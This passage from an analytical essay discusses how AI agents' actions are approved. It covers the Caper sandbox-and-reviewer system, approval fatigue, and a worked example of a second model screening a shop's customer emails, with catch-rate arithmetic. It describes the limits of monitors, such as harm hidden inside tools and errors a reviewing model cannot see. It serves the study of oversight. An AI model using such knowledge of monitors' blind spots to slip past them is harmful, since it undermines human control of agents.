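The usual reply is that people approve almost everything. Claude Code's users approved 93% of prompts in March, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. Wang and colleagues agree that frequent prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", and compare this with browser security warnings, which people once clicked away in large numbers. Researchers responded by making those warnings rarer and clearer, and Wang and colleagues want the same for agents' prompts. They propose that models raise ambiguities before the work begins and draft rules for the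 user to edit, while the user keeps the final say.

The two sides partly address different questions. Wang and colleagues ask where knowledge of the user's intent comes from, while Anthropic's experiment measures whether people use that knowledge when a prompt appears. Even if only the owner knows what she wants, she may still approve a reply that contradicts it.

### The test of a message

A reviewer can get better evidence about a shell command by trying it first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and reports the changes to a separate model, which decides whether to keep or reverse them.

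The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and between 14.8% and 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks in which the researchers had hidden the harm inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and between 35.3% and 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. The researchers built the second set to show what reading the command misses, so it favours a system that can observe effects.

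A message can't be rehearsed this way. Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network. The shop can preview the recipient, text and attachments, but the email's effect depends on how a customer reads it, which happens after the commit point.

A reviewer can still compare an email with written rules. Suppose the drafting model ends the kettle reply with "There's no need to send the kettle back." The refund is correct, the address matches the order, and the sentence breaks none of the owner's written rules. But she needs the customer to return the kettle, because her supplier has told her by phone that it will credit her only if it can inspect the broken kettles, and she hasn't written this down.

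A second model would receive the same material whether or not the supplier had called, so, as with the lookups that Zhao and colleagues analysed, it would be equally likely to approve the sentence in both cases, however capable it was. The owner would spot the problem at once if she read to the end of the reply.

Auto mode's standard is hard to apply to a newly written email, because it treats whatever the agent chose as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and the model has chosen nearly every word. A strict reading would hold every reply, while a lenient one would treat "answer the customer" as permission for any polite sentence on the subject, which repeats the usual error of mistaking a related remark for consent.

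In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong. Ten break a written rule or contradict the order record, and ten conflict with something only the owner knows. The table shows how many each kind of approver could catch. It uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, 89% for the model and 13.6% for people, and the 90% for an attentive owner from the earlier calculation. Rates for emails could be quite different.

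| Approver | Rule or record errors caught | Errors only the owner could know | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 8.9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8.9 |
| Owner who clicks through | 1.4 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 | 2.7 |
| Owner who reads carefully | 9.0 of 10 | 9.0 of 10 | 18.0 |
| Second model, then an owner who clicks through | 9.0 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 | 10.4 |

If a share *s* of the errors is of a kind the model can recognise, and it catches a share *k* of those, it catches *sk* of all errors, while the owner catches *r*. The model does better when

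*s* > *r*/*k*.

With *r* at 13.6% and *k* at 89%, the second model catches more errors than the owner if *s* exceeds only about 15%. If the owner catches 90%, the model can't match her even with *s* at 100%, because *k* limits it to 89%. A second model is therefore worth adding when people approve almost everything, but the ten errors that only the owner could know about still go out if she stops reading.

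Sending her only the replies the model flags would not help with those ten, because the model has no reason to flag them. She would have to read replies it had approved, or put what she knows into the rules. After the supplier's call, she could add "Ask for broken kettles back," and the second model could then enforce that rule in every later reply. Wang and colleagues' argument for user-written rules applies here, since the model no longer has to guess.

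The person can't write down every preference in advance, because some occur to her only when she sees a particular sentence. To find out how common these are, she could read a few dozen replies that the second model has approved, mark each one she would have changed, and note whether a written rule could have caught the problem. The share of replies with problems no rule could have caught is an estimate of how often unwanted replies would still go out if the model approved them alone.
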